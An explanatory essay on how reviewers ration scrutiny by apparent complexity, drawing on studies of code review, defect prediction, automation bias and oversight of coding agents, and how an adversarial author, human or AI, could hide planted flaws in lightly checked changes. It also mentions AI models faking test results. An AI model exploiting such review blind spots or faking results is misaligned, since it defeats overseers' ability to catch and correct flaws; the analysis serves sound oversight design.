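# Rationing Review by Apparent Complexity, and How Adversaries Can Exploit It

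## Why review is rationed and what triage means

Review is the checking of one party's work by another, either before the work takes effect or soon afterwards. Programmers read each other's code, tax officers examine returns, insurers investigate claims, and AI companies check what their models produce. In most of these places, work arrives faster than anyone can check it closely, so somebody has to decide which items to read carefully and which to pass after a glance. They often decide by how complicated an item looks. A senior engineer might spend an afternoon on an edit that touches forty files but only glance at a two-line fix. This is a reasonable way to allocate attention if problems are mostly in complicated work, but it works less well if somebody who wants bad work to pass has noticed the habit, because they can try to make that work look simple.

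### What an overseer does

An overseer is a person or automated system that checks work before or after it takes effect. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing a process's output with a benchmark, such as a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on that comparison by correcting an output, halting the process, passing the case to someone else or redesigning the system. In their hospital example, an AI tool flags suspected bleeding on head scans, emergency doctors use the flags to make decisions, and a senior radiologist audits those decisions afterwards.

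Gaube and colleagues write about people who oversee AI, but the same two activities also describe the work of a tax inspector or an AI model that reads other models' code, so the word applies to them too. They list available time among the conditions for oversight to work, and it is the condition that fails most predictably.

### Why close checking is scarce

A careful check takes time from someone who understands the work, and there are never many such people. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as an inequality:

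V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one item takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Forty items a week at two hours each need eighty hours. If the reviewers have sixty, either ten items go unread or each item gets an hour and a half. Patent offices provide some evidence of what happens when reviewers spend less time on each item. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, which were on average less valid.

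Naito also argues that if the load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage every year while hiring and training increase capacity only linearly, load will eventually overtake capacity, whatever the starting margin. Adding reviewers delays this less than one might expect. If load grows at 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the premises. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nothing grows at 30% a year for ever. If capacity also compounds, at least as fast as load, load never overtakes it.

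Generative AI raises V, and often L as well, because it reduces the effort of producing work more than the effort of checking it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 code changes at a mid-sized software company. (A code change is a proposed edit to software, also called a diff or a pull request.) In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the volume of changes had grown 3.1-fold over early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume also grew, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

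The remaining human review also got thinner. The share of changes with at least one reviewer comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer kept commenting on roughly three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became no more common, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reverts are a coarse measure, because they only happen once somebody has noticed a problem. The company also put no limit on its engineers' AI use, so the increase in code was probably larger there than at most firms.

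Other data support this. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that successive AI tools had raised coding activity by 180% but software releases by only 30%, a gap consistent with human bottlenecks later in the process. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that lines of code per human-landed change at Meta rose 106% in a year.

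Companies are trying the obvious remedy, which is to have AI do the reviewing too. Where He and colleagues did their study, the share of changes reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. If AI reviewers improve as fast as AI authors speed up, review capacity compounds too and Naito's crossing may never arrive. Naito replies that a fallible checker itself needs checking, and that a person who is accountable for the result cannot meet that duty by relying on a machine nobody has verified.

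I would not settle that argument on principle, and so far the relief for human reviewers is hard to find in the data.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Most respondents (68%) thought AI had made their own reviewing faster, while 11% thought it had made it slower. Yet none of the survey's measures of AI review use was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. Automated review needs rationing as well. One developer they interviewed runs software that sets the number of agents, the models and the amount of computation for each review according to its priority.

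### Triage rules and blind spots

The review budget is the amount of close checking an overseer can do in a given period, which can be measured in hours, money or cases. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question AI researchers about work they have signed off, to find out whether any human understands it. Even in this proposal, the auditors can hold only a limited number of audits.

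The budget covers deep reviews, which are careful and take a lot of effort. Every other item gets a light check, such as a skim or a run of automated tests. He and colleagues draw a roughly similar distinction in real life between commented reviews and silent approvals. The match is imperfect because a reviewer may read every line of a good change and have nothing to add.

A triage rule determines which items get a deep review, much as triage in medicine means ordering patients by urgency. The rule may be a written policy or an unwritten habit. It can be based on who wrote the item, how much harm a mistake in it would do, or its apparent complexity. Apparent complexity is how complicated an item looks from features visible before anyone examines it, such as its size or the number of files it touches. Some overseers choose part of the sample by chance, and a deep review of an item picked that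 way, with a known probability, is a random audit.

NIST, the US standards agency, now uses a written triage rule for the government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities (NIST, 2026). It used to try to analyse every entry, adding details such as a severity score and the products affected. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The agency's staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear the backlog. Since 15 April 2026, they have prioritised the entries with the greatest potential for widespread impact. The rest appear in the catalogue as "lowest priority", with no date for analysis. Abdullahi (2026) reported that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

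This rule sorts entries by likely impact, not by complexity. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact entries, a weakness any triage rule can have, and invites users to email when they want an entry analysed. These requests help only with entries that someone outside the agency has already looked at and worried about.

A blind spot is a class of items checked so lightly that the overseer is unlikely to find the flaws in it. Any rule that concentrates a fixed review budget on one class of items risks creating a blind spot in another. The harm depends on how many flaws the blind spot contains and how they got there.

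### Accidents and adversaries

An accidental flaw is an unintended mistake, such as a misread requirement or a forgotten edge case. A planted flaw is one that somebody introduced on purpose. Gaube and colleagues treat detecting inaccurate outputs and spotting malicious manipulation as separate parts of an overseer's work, and this distinction matters when attention is short. Accidental flaws occur where people and machines tend to slip. An overseer can learn those places from past cases, and checking them does not cause the mistakes to occur elsewhere. But someone planting a flaw can put it where the overseer seems least likely to look, so its location may depend on the triage rule itself.

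It can be unclear whether an AI author introduced a flaw on purpose. Bodkin and colleagues list faked test results among the problems that careless reviewers of AI output may miss. If a model fakes a result because its training rewarded passing tests, the flaw is neither a simple mistake nor simple sabotage. What matters in practice is whether the flaw would turn up somewhere else if the triage rule were different.

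An adversary is an author, human or AI, who wants a flaw to pass review and adapts to the triage rule. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) formally models this kind of adaptation. In the basic version of the model, an agency commits to a probability of auditing each kind of claim, and claimants see those probabilities before deciding what to report. One example is a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Someone above the limit can compare the payment with the penalty multiplied by the chance of an audit, and lie if the payment is larger.

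The model's assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to the agency. Claimants know the exact audit probabilities, and where several patterns of reporting are possible, they settle on the one that is worst for the agency. Real adversaries usually know less, but a programmer who has submitted a hundred changes to the same team has a fair idea of what its members read.

### A thousand changes a week

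Suppose a software team receives 1,000 code changes a week. Before anyone reads them, 100 look complex and 900 look simple. The team can do 100 deep reviews a week, and the remaining 900 changes get a light check. If a change contains a flaw, a deep review catches it 80% of the time and a light check 10% of the time. Giving every change a deep review would take ten times the team's capacity for deep reviews.

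The numbers are only for illustration. In the example, every deep review takes the same amount of time, although a complex change normally takes longer to read. Flaws are also equally easy to find in simple-looking and complex-looking changes. The example doesn't specify how many of the changes contain flaws, or whether those flaws are accidental or planted.

The team can deeply review 100 changes, and exactly 100 look complex. It is therefore tempting to spend every deep review on those, which would cover every change that anyone was nervous about but leave the other 900 without a deep review.

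Reviewers may not examine complex changes more closely, although the question assumes that they do. A huge change is tiring to read, and a tired reviewer may just approve it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of developers said that a change they reviewed was too large at least half the time, and 35% said that they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests). But the two percentages come from separate survey questions, so they cannot show that the oversized changes were the ones people skimmed.

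Reviewers can also defer a difficult change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written changes and found that willingness to review depended on factors such as a bounded scope and a clear rationale. Without them, respondents were more likely to defer the change, pass it to someone else, audit it or reject it. Deferral differs from rubber-stamping because a change that is still waiting has not yet done any harm.

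However, earlier research found that larger changes attract more review attention, which is why He and colleagues adjust for size in their analysis. This doesn't rule out lighter review of large changes, which can draw more comments in total but fewer per line. Each team would have to measure which way its own reviewers lean, and the answer matters as much to an adversary as to the team. If reviewers approve large changes with little scrutiny, an adversary can hide a flaw better in a thousand-line edit and gains nothing by disguising it as a two-line fix.

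## Looking complex, being hard to check, being wrong and being harmful

An overseer who sorts work by apparent complexity usually wants to estimate one of three other quantities: verification effort, which is the time a competent reviewer needs to establish whether an item is right; the probability of a flaw, which is the chance that the item is wrong; or harm, which is the damage a flaw would do if it got through. A complicated item may rank higher on any of these. But an item can rank high on any one of the four quantities, including apparent complexity, and low on any other.

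| Quantities | How they come apart |
|---|---|
| Apparent complexity and verification effort | A tool renames a function in 300 files. The change is huge, but a reviewer can rerun the tool and compare the results. |
| Apparent complexity and probability of a flaw | A programmer exports 5,000 lines of postcodes from an official database. The file is long and probably correct. |
| Apparent complexity and harm | A one-character edit moves the decimal point in a price. |
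| Verification effort and probability of a flaw | People often mistype account numbers, which take seconds to check against an invoice. |
| Verification effort and harm | Few people can check the physics of smoke in a video game, and a mistake there hurts nobody. |
| Probability of a flaw and harm | Spelling mistakes are common in code comments, which the computer ignores. |

Apart from apparent complexity, these quantities determine what an hour of review is worth. For the team with 1,000 changes a week, a deep review raises the chance of catching a flaw from 10% to 80%. If p is the probability of a flaw, H the harm and t the extra hours that a deep review takes, then:

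value of an hour of deep review = 0.7 × p × H / t

Suppose an 800-line change to an internal dashboard has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cost $2,000, and takes two hours to review. Each hour of review saves $140 on average. A two-line change to the payment system might have a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would cost $1 million, and take half an hour to review. Each hour of review then saves $14,000 on average. Apparent complexity is not in the formula, so it is useful in a triage rule only if it helps to predict p, H or t.

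### Counting complexity

Most measures of complexity are simple counts. Lines changed is the number of lines an edit adds plus the number it deletes, and files touched is the number of files it alters. Churn is how much a piece of code changes over a period, counted in edits or lines, although some researchers also use the word for the size of a single edit. Software can calculate all of these from a project's history before anyone reads the code.

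Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, measures the branching in a function. If a diagram of the function has N steps and E arrows between them, its cyclomatic complexity is E − N + 2. For most functions this equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Here is a short function in the C language, simplified from Apple's code for secure connections:

```c
int verify(void) {
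    int err;
    if ((err = add_to_hash()) != 0)
        goto fail;
    if ((err = finish_hash()) != 0)
        goto fail;
    err = check_signature();
fail:
    return err;
}
```

Each step returns 0 if it succeeds, and `goto fail` jumps to the last line. The function has two decisions, so its complexity is 3. The diagram gives the same answer, since it has six steps (two tests, two jumps, the signature check and the return) and seven arrows, and 7 − 6 + 2 = 3.

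### Whether complex code is harder to understand

The counts are easy to compute, but they poorly predict whether a particular person will understand the code. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues asked 63 programmers, most of them students, to read Java methods from ten well-known systems. Participants who said they understood a method answered three questions about it with the code hidden. The researchers compared the 444 evaluations with 121 measures, including cyclomatic complexity, line counts and the reader's own experience. No measure had a correlation stronger than about 0.16 with any indicator of understanding, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

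Combining the measures helped somewhat. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of questions people answered correctly. But the best model for classifying methods as understood or not was still wrong a third of the time. In about a fifth of the evaluations, the participant claimed to understand the method and then got at least two of the three questions wrong. A reviewer who makes that mistake may approve code they have misread.

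One of their examples is four lines of code that create a web client, fetch the cookies stored for an address, write them to a log and attach them to the client. The names are clear and the code looks simple, but a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether fetching a cookie might fail, return nothing or change something else. To find out, they would have to read the documentation, if there is any.

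*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) reports a more encouraging result for a newer measure. Cognitive Complexity adds a point for each break in a program's straight-line flow, and more points when loops and conditions sit inside one another. The researchers pooled ten experiments covering 427 pieces of code. The measure had a correlation of 0.54 with the time people took, but only −0.13 with how many answers they got right. Readers may make up for difficult code by spending longer on it, as the researchers suggest, but a reviewer with a fixed half-hour cannot.

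Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from their statistical methods. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over all readers of each piece of code, while Scalabrino and colleagues analysed individual evaluations, where differences between readers obscure the pattern. Those differences are large enough that understanding depended slightly more on the reader than on the code. Newer machine-learning predictors have also had limited accuracy. In *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) attribute this to noisy data about human comprehension.

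Size is still a reasonable guide to reading time when the difference is as large as that between a two-line change and a thousand-line one. Scalabrino and colleagues chose methods of about 30 to 70 lines to exclude trivial and enormous ones, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. Size is much less reliable for choosing between two medium-sized changes, or for finding the short one that nobody on the team understands.

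### Where accidental flaws turn up

Complexity predicts accidental flaws better. *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* (Purushothaman and Perry, 2005) examined the history of a large software system and found that a one-line change had a less than 4% chance of introducing a fault. Nearly 10% of the changes made during maintenance were one-liners. A 4% rate is low for a whole change but not obviously low for a single line, since a thousand-line change with that rate per line would contain about 40 faults.

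Edits that contribute to vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, also tend to be larger. Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013), in *When a patch goes bad*, traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 edits that contributed to them. On average, these edits had more than twice the churn of other edits, even after adjusting for the amount of code. An edit was also twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability if its author was new to that code, which suggests that size is not the only factor.

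Edits that introduce vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, vary widely in size. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,464 catalogued vulnerabilities. The median edit that introduced one added 56 lines, but a quarter of these edits added 14 or fewer. The median edit that fixed one added four lines. Comparing the two groups doesn't show how risky a large edit is, because it leaves out ordinary edits that did no damage. Tracing vulnerabilities to the edits that introduced them is also approximate, since maintainers often combine several small edits into one before accepting them. One of the larger edits introduced a vulnerability while renaming variables, so even a change that looks mechanical may need checking.

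Researchers have used these patterns for just-in-time defect prediction, which estimates how likely a change is to introduce a defect when a programmer submits it. *Raise or Check?* (2026) lists the usual inputs, which include how widely the change is spread across files, how many lines it adds or deletes, whether it fixes a defect and how experienced its author is. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2012) tested this approach on 11 open-source and commercial projects. With a fifth of the effort needed to inspect every change, a reviewer following the study's model would inspect 35% of the changes that introduced defects, compared with about 20% if they chose changes at random. The model helps, but almost two-thirds of the defective changes would still go uninspected.

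Vulnerabilities are harder to predict than ordinary defects because they are rare. In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) built models to pick out vulnerable files in Firefox and a version of the Linux kernel. Models that combined complexity, churn and information about who had edited each file found over 80% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the others. Suppose a project has 10,000 files and 140 are vulnerable, which is about the highest share in their data. Such a model would find 112 of the vulnerable files and flag up to 2,465 sound ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be right.

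Complexity on its own did worse. In Firefox, models that used only complexity measures cut the number of files to inspect by 61% to 72% compared with choosing files at random. But complex files are long, so the models cut the lines of code to inspect by 7% at most, and at worst slightly increased them. If review time grows with the number of lines read, ranking files by complexity alone saved very little time. In the Linux kernel, the complexity-only models never reached the researchers' target of finding 70% of vulnerable files with less than 25% false alarms. Models based on churn or on who had edited the files reached it in more than half of the trials.

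*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests which features of a code change predict a failure in live software. Its dataset combines 149 changes that had caused incidents at Amazon's Prime Video, identified from incident reports, with 2,831 that had not. Each model's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, combines the share of risky changes it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model given only the volume of each change, such as lines added and files touched, scored 0.565. One given only the structure of the code, including nesting, cyclomatic complexity and file length, scored 0.809. The full model scored 0.846, and removing the volume measures made no meaningful difference (0.848).

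On this evidence, a two-line edit to a tangled file may deserve more concern than a long edit to a tidy one. But the evidence is limited because the risky edits came from the 40 software packages with the most incident-causing changes, and Kurup and colleagues did not test the model on edits made after those it learned from. A measurement such as file length can also identify a particular file, so the model may partly have learned which files had already caused trouble. That would still help catch accidents in the same files, but it would be weaker evidence about complexity.

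How likely code is to contain a mistake is also different from how dangerous it is. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Bugs found before release were only weakly associated with vulnerabilities found afterwards. None of the files with the most bugs for their size were among those with the most vulnerabilities for their size. Damage can also come from outside the program code. Meta, which automatically scores the risk of its code changes, reports that changes to configuration, the settings that control running software, account for another large category of incidents.

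### Two small edits

In February 2014, Apple released an urgent fix for a flaw in how its devices made secure connections. The faulty function was supposed to check a digital signature proving that a server was what it claimed to be. It resembled the short function above, except that a line appeared twice:

```c
    if ((err = add_to_hash()) != 0)
        goto fail;
        goto fail;
```

In C, an `if` without braces controls only the next statement. The indentation makes the second `goto fail` look conditional, but the computer runs it every time the first test finds no error. At that point `err` is 0, which means success, so the function skips the signature check and returns 0 as though the signature were valid. An attacker on the same public wifi network could pose as a bank's website and read what the customer sent. The flaw had been in iPhone software since iOS 6, released in 2012.

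The extra line does not increase cyclomatic complexity. The text of the short function still contains two decisions, which gives a complexity of 3. If we count only the code that can still run, one decision is left and the complexity is 2, so the broken function is simpler than the working one by that measure. The flaw was also easy to verify, because a test with a bad signature or a compiler warning about code that can never run would have exposed it. Apple publishes this code by release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the duplicate line was added alone or as part of a larger edit.

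The Debian case was much harder to check. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, includes OpenSSL, a library that other programs use for encryption. The debugging tool Valgrind had warned that OpenSSL was using memory whose contents nobody had set. A Debian maintainer traced the warnings to two lines of code and asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing them. One of OpenSSL's developers replied that he favoured removing them if it helped with debugging. In 2006 the maintainer disabled both lines.

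The two lines were nearly identical but did different jobs. One mixed leftover memory contents into the random-number generator, and losing it mattered little. The other mixed in almost all of the real randomness. Without it, only the process ID, a number the operating system assigns to each running program, varied from one run to the next. By default there were at most 32,768 process IDs, so a given type of computer could generate only 32,768 different keys of each kind and length. An attacker making 20 guesses a second could try them all in about 27 minutes.

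Each key still looked random, and the programs ran normally with fewer warnings. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to work out what data every part of the library passed to those lines, or generate thousands of keys and notice the repeats. Debian announced the problem in May 2008, about 20 months after the first affected release. Administrators then had to find and replace weak keys, including those copied to computers that did not run Debian.

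These cases are famous because they went so badly, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a tiny edit causes a disaster. Purushothaman and Perry's figure suggests that most tiny edits are fine. But the harm in both cases depended on what the code did and how many people relied on it. An overseer could have known that without reading the edits, because one was in a signature check and the other in a random-number generator. Ranking edits by line count would have put both near the bottom of the review queue.

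Complexity can therefore be a fair predictor of accidental flaws but a poor predictor of harm, and an even worse one of intent. The duplicate `goto fail` was probably an editing slip, but the line would look the same if somebody had planted it. Defect-prediction models are trained mostly on accidental flaws, which are a poor guide to where somebody would plant one.

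## How human reviewers treat small and large code changes

Larger changes tend to get more review attention in total, but they may get less per line. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a 10-line change and fifty minutes on a 1,000-line change has spent ten times as long on the larger one, but only a tenth as long on each line. Several studies of real projects suggest a pattern like this, although researchers know much less about how closely people read very small changes.

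### Large changes

The best-known figures come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product over ten months. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool they used, ran the study and summarised it in CM Crossroads. The study ended in May 2006 and covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review went above 200 lines. Smart Bear advised reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The average review in the study covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few very large changes may account for much of that.

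Smart Bear also concluded that lightweight review works well, and it had a commercial interest in the results because its product supported that kind of review. The bigger problem is the measure, defects found per line. This rate falls if reviewers get careless, but also if large changes contain fewer defects per line to begin with, as copied or machine-generated code often does. Small changes also easily produce extreme rates. One defect found in a ten-line change is a rate of 100 per thousand lines, and reviewers would have to find 100 defects in a 1,000-line change to match it.

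Reviewers who read faster found fewer defects per line, and Smart Bear concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all. The same objection applies here, since some of the fast reviewers may just have had easy code.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides a larger and more independent record. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015) examined 28,127 reviews of changes that entered Mozilla's code in 2013. For each later bug fix, they identified the change that had last touched the lines the fix removed, and counted any review that had approved that change as having missed a bug. By this measure, 54% of reviews missed one. The true figure is probably lower, because Mozilla's records did not distinguish bug fixes from new features. The researchers also checked 429 of the links between fixes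 and earlier changes by hand and found that 9% were false because they involved only formatting, comments or blank lines.

At Mozilla, reviewers were more likely to miss a bug when a change had more lines or touched more files. This held for the project as a whole and for each of the three modules analysed separately. Reviewers with long queues of pending requests were also more likely to miss bugs, while experienced reviewers were less likely to.

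These results could arise even if people read large changes as carefully as small ones. Suppose that every line has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a bug that even a careful reader would miss. A ten-line change then has a 1% chance of carrying a bug past review, and a 500-line change has a 39% chance. The Mozilla data cannot separate this effect from fatigue, because they don't include the bugs that reviewers caught. They also exclude changes above 650 lines, the largest 5%, because many of those were bulk imports or mass edits.

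Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, avoided part of this problem with a case-control design, which starts from two known outcomes and looks back for differences. They searched 404,878 reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system led by Google, and identified 516 that had caught a security defect. They compared these with reviews that had missed security defects, starting from 239 defects that had escaped. Every change in the comparison therefore contained a security defect. Reviewers were less likely to catch it when the change was spread over more directories, and more likely when the review took longer. But the escaped defects were often of different kinds from the caught ones, so some may have been harder to see.

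### Approval without much reading

A project can require review of every change and still have reviewers who read very little of the code. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They measured coverage (the share of changes that were reviewed) and participation (how involved the reviewers were). For each directory of code, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release, and adjusted for other likely causes of defects, such as the directory's size, complexity and earlier defects.

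Directories with low review coverage had up to two extra defects, and those with low participation had up to five. Coverage was a statistically significant predictor in only two of the four releases, possibly because it was already close to complete in most of them. About 98% of the changes in Qt 5.0 had a linked review, compared with 39% in VTK. Once nearly every change is approved, the remaining differences are in how much work reviewers put into each one. Directories that reviewers neglect may also have other problems, so random assignment, as in Meta's trial of extra reviewers, would be a better test of cause and effect.

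Participation is also hard to measure, because counting comments or people on an update list doesn't measure how closely anyone read the code. In the Mozilla data, Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers missed fewer bugs when more developers joined the discussion. But reviewers missed bugs more often when more people were on the list to receive updates and, in two of the four datasets, when the reviewer wrote more comments. Changes with problems probably draw more comments, and people join a mailing list for many reasons.

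### Experiments with known flaws

Experiments can remove some of this uncertainty because the researchers know which flaws are in the code. Di Biase and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review a change to a small arcade game. The change was about 100 lines long, touched seven files and contained three flaws that the researchers had inserted. It had two unrelated parts, one giving new behaviour to one enemy and the other reorganising code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received both parts as one change, and the other half received them separately.

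Splitting the change did not help people find the flaws. The group with the combined change found 20 and the split group found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups took about 14 minutes on average. The split did reduce false alarms, from six to one. One explanation is that 100 lines is well under Smart Bear's limit, so these reviewers could manage the change without splitting it. The experiment provides little evidence about a 2,000-line change, and with 14 people in each group it could easily have missed a modest effect.

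The participants knew to look for mistakes and had practised on the same game, but together they found fewer than half of the flaws they could have found. Only one person noticed the third flaw. In the example of 1,000 changes a week, deep reviews catch 80% of flaws. That rate looks generous in comparison, although reviewers who know their own code well may do better than the participants did.

*Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024) opens with a fictional reviewer, Alice, who triages by apparent complexity. She has three changes to review and her own work to finish, so she spends most of her time on the largest change and quickly approves a ten-line bug fix from Bob, a junior developer. The fix introduces another bug in a file that has a long history of them and that Bob had never edited before.

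To test whether a warning would help someone like Alice, the researchers built a tool that shows a risk estimate for each change. The estimate depends on the author's experience and on how often the affected files and functions have had bugs. The researchers left out the change's size, partly because a reviewer can already see it. Each participant ranked three real changes to a Java library by risk and then reviewed them for defects. None of the changes was longer than 200 lines.

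Of the 26 people with the tool, 13 found at least one known defect, compared with 5 of the 22 without it. On average, people with the tool found 30% of the known defects and the others found 12%. Those with the tool also ranked the changes more accurately. The difference in defects found per hour was not quite statistically significant. The researchers had hoped for at least 106 participants but had 48 after excluding people who had not finished or had not reviewed the code properly, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

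The experiment did not test what happens when the risk estimate is wrong. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose changes whose estimates matched the number of defects per line, and left errors in the estimates for later research. The change with the lowest defect density in each set had no known defects, so participants lost nothing by skimming it. Wrong estimates are the important case for triage, because a misleadingly low one might persuade a reviewer to skip a change they would otherwise have read.

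### When nothing seems wrong

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in airport security and medical screening, where people look for things that are rarely there. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were rare, even though the tools were no harder to see.

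People may miss some rare targets because they press the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that rarity no longer increased misses when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many had noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that, even with the chance to correct themselves, people still missed many rare targets in a more complicated baggage search. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that rarity mostly changed how much evidence people wanted before they reported a target. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

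Small code changes provide similar conditions. Few one-line changes introduce a fault, so a reviewer may correctly approve dozens in a row and naturally expect no fault in the next one. The comparison is limited, though, because code review can also require understanding what the code does. A reviewer could spot Apple's duplicated line by eye, but had to know what the deleted lines did to see the Debian flaw. It is reasonable to guess that the rare-target effect occurs in code review, but none of the evidence here measures it.

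Automated checks can make the problem worse, because people who rely on a machine to warn them may treat the absence of a warning as evidence that all is well. Researchers call this automation complacency when people monitor a reliable system less carefully, and automation bias when they let its advice replace their own judgment. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students in a simulated cockpit had to watch gauges and respond to certain events, and some had a computer aid that usually pointed the events out. When the aid missed an event that was visible on the gauges, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time.

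Workload also affects how well people monitor automated systems. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people were much worse at noticing failures in a consistently reliable system than in one whose reliability varied, but only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. When monitoring was their only job, they did it well. Most code reviewers are closer to the busy condition, since they also have their own code to write. Almost every change they see also comes with an automated aid, because tests have usually run before anyone starts reading. Passed tests are useful evidence, but only about the things somebody thought to test.

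### People supervising coding agents

Coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write and test software with little help, repeatedly put people in this position. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect, which passed the checks. The researchers recorded what the participants clicked and looked at, their heart activity, and how confident they felt.

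Participants readily noticed the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects, and many remained highly confident even then. Some made only generic checks or never ran a test that could have exposed the problem. Others saw evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it. So a reviewer can open files, run the program and scroll through the code without ever checking for what would reveal the flaw.

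The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately rationed their attention this way, while others noticed they were checking less only after something went wrong. One interviewee started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist, but a silent defect would not have prompted this change.

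Professional developers describe similar habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Some developers checked more carefully when more was at stake. One approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another let agents work almost without restriction on prototypes.

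Few of the developers watched an agent while it worked. Most preferred to review the finished code, but there was a lot of it and they hadn't written it, so they took shortcuts. Many read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries and file names for anything odd. One asked two agents the same question and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which does not help if both make the same mistake.

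These shortcuts save time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that some are unavoidable because agents produce too much for anyone to follow in full. But each replaces the code with something easier to read. All of them can miss a flaw that leaves the plan, tests and summary looking normal, regardless of the size of the change.

The developers also deferred to agents in areas they didn't know well. One read every line of a feature written in Go before shipping it, but had not known the programming language a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said. A record of this review would look thorough, even though the developer lacked the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake. Interviews cannot show how often such lapses let defects through, and these developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Longer tasks would probably make the shortcuts more tempting.

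### Skimming and giving up

Reviewers may approve a small change or a huge one in under a minute, but for different reasons. Those who skim a small change don't expect to find a problem. Those who give up on a huge change may well suspect one, but finding it would take more time, energy or knowledge than they have. Unfamiliar code can have the same effect as long code, as the Go example shows.

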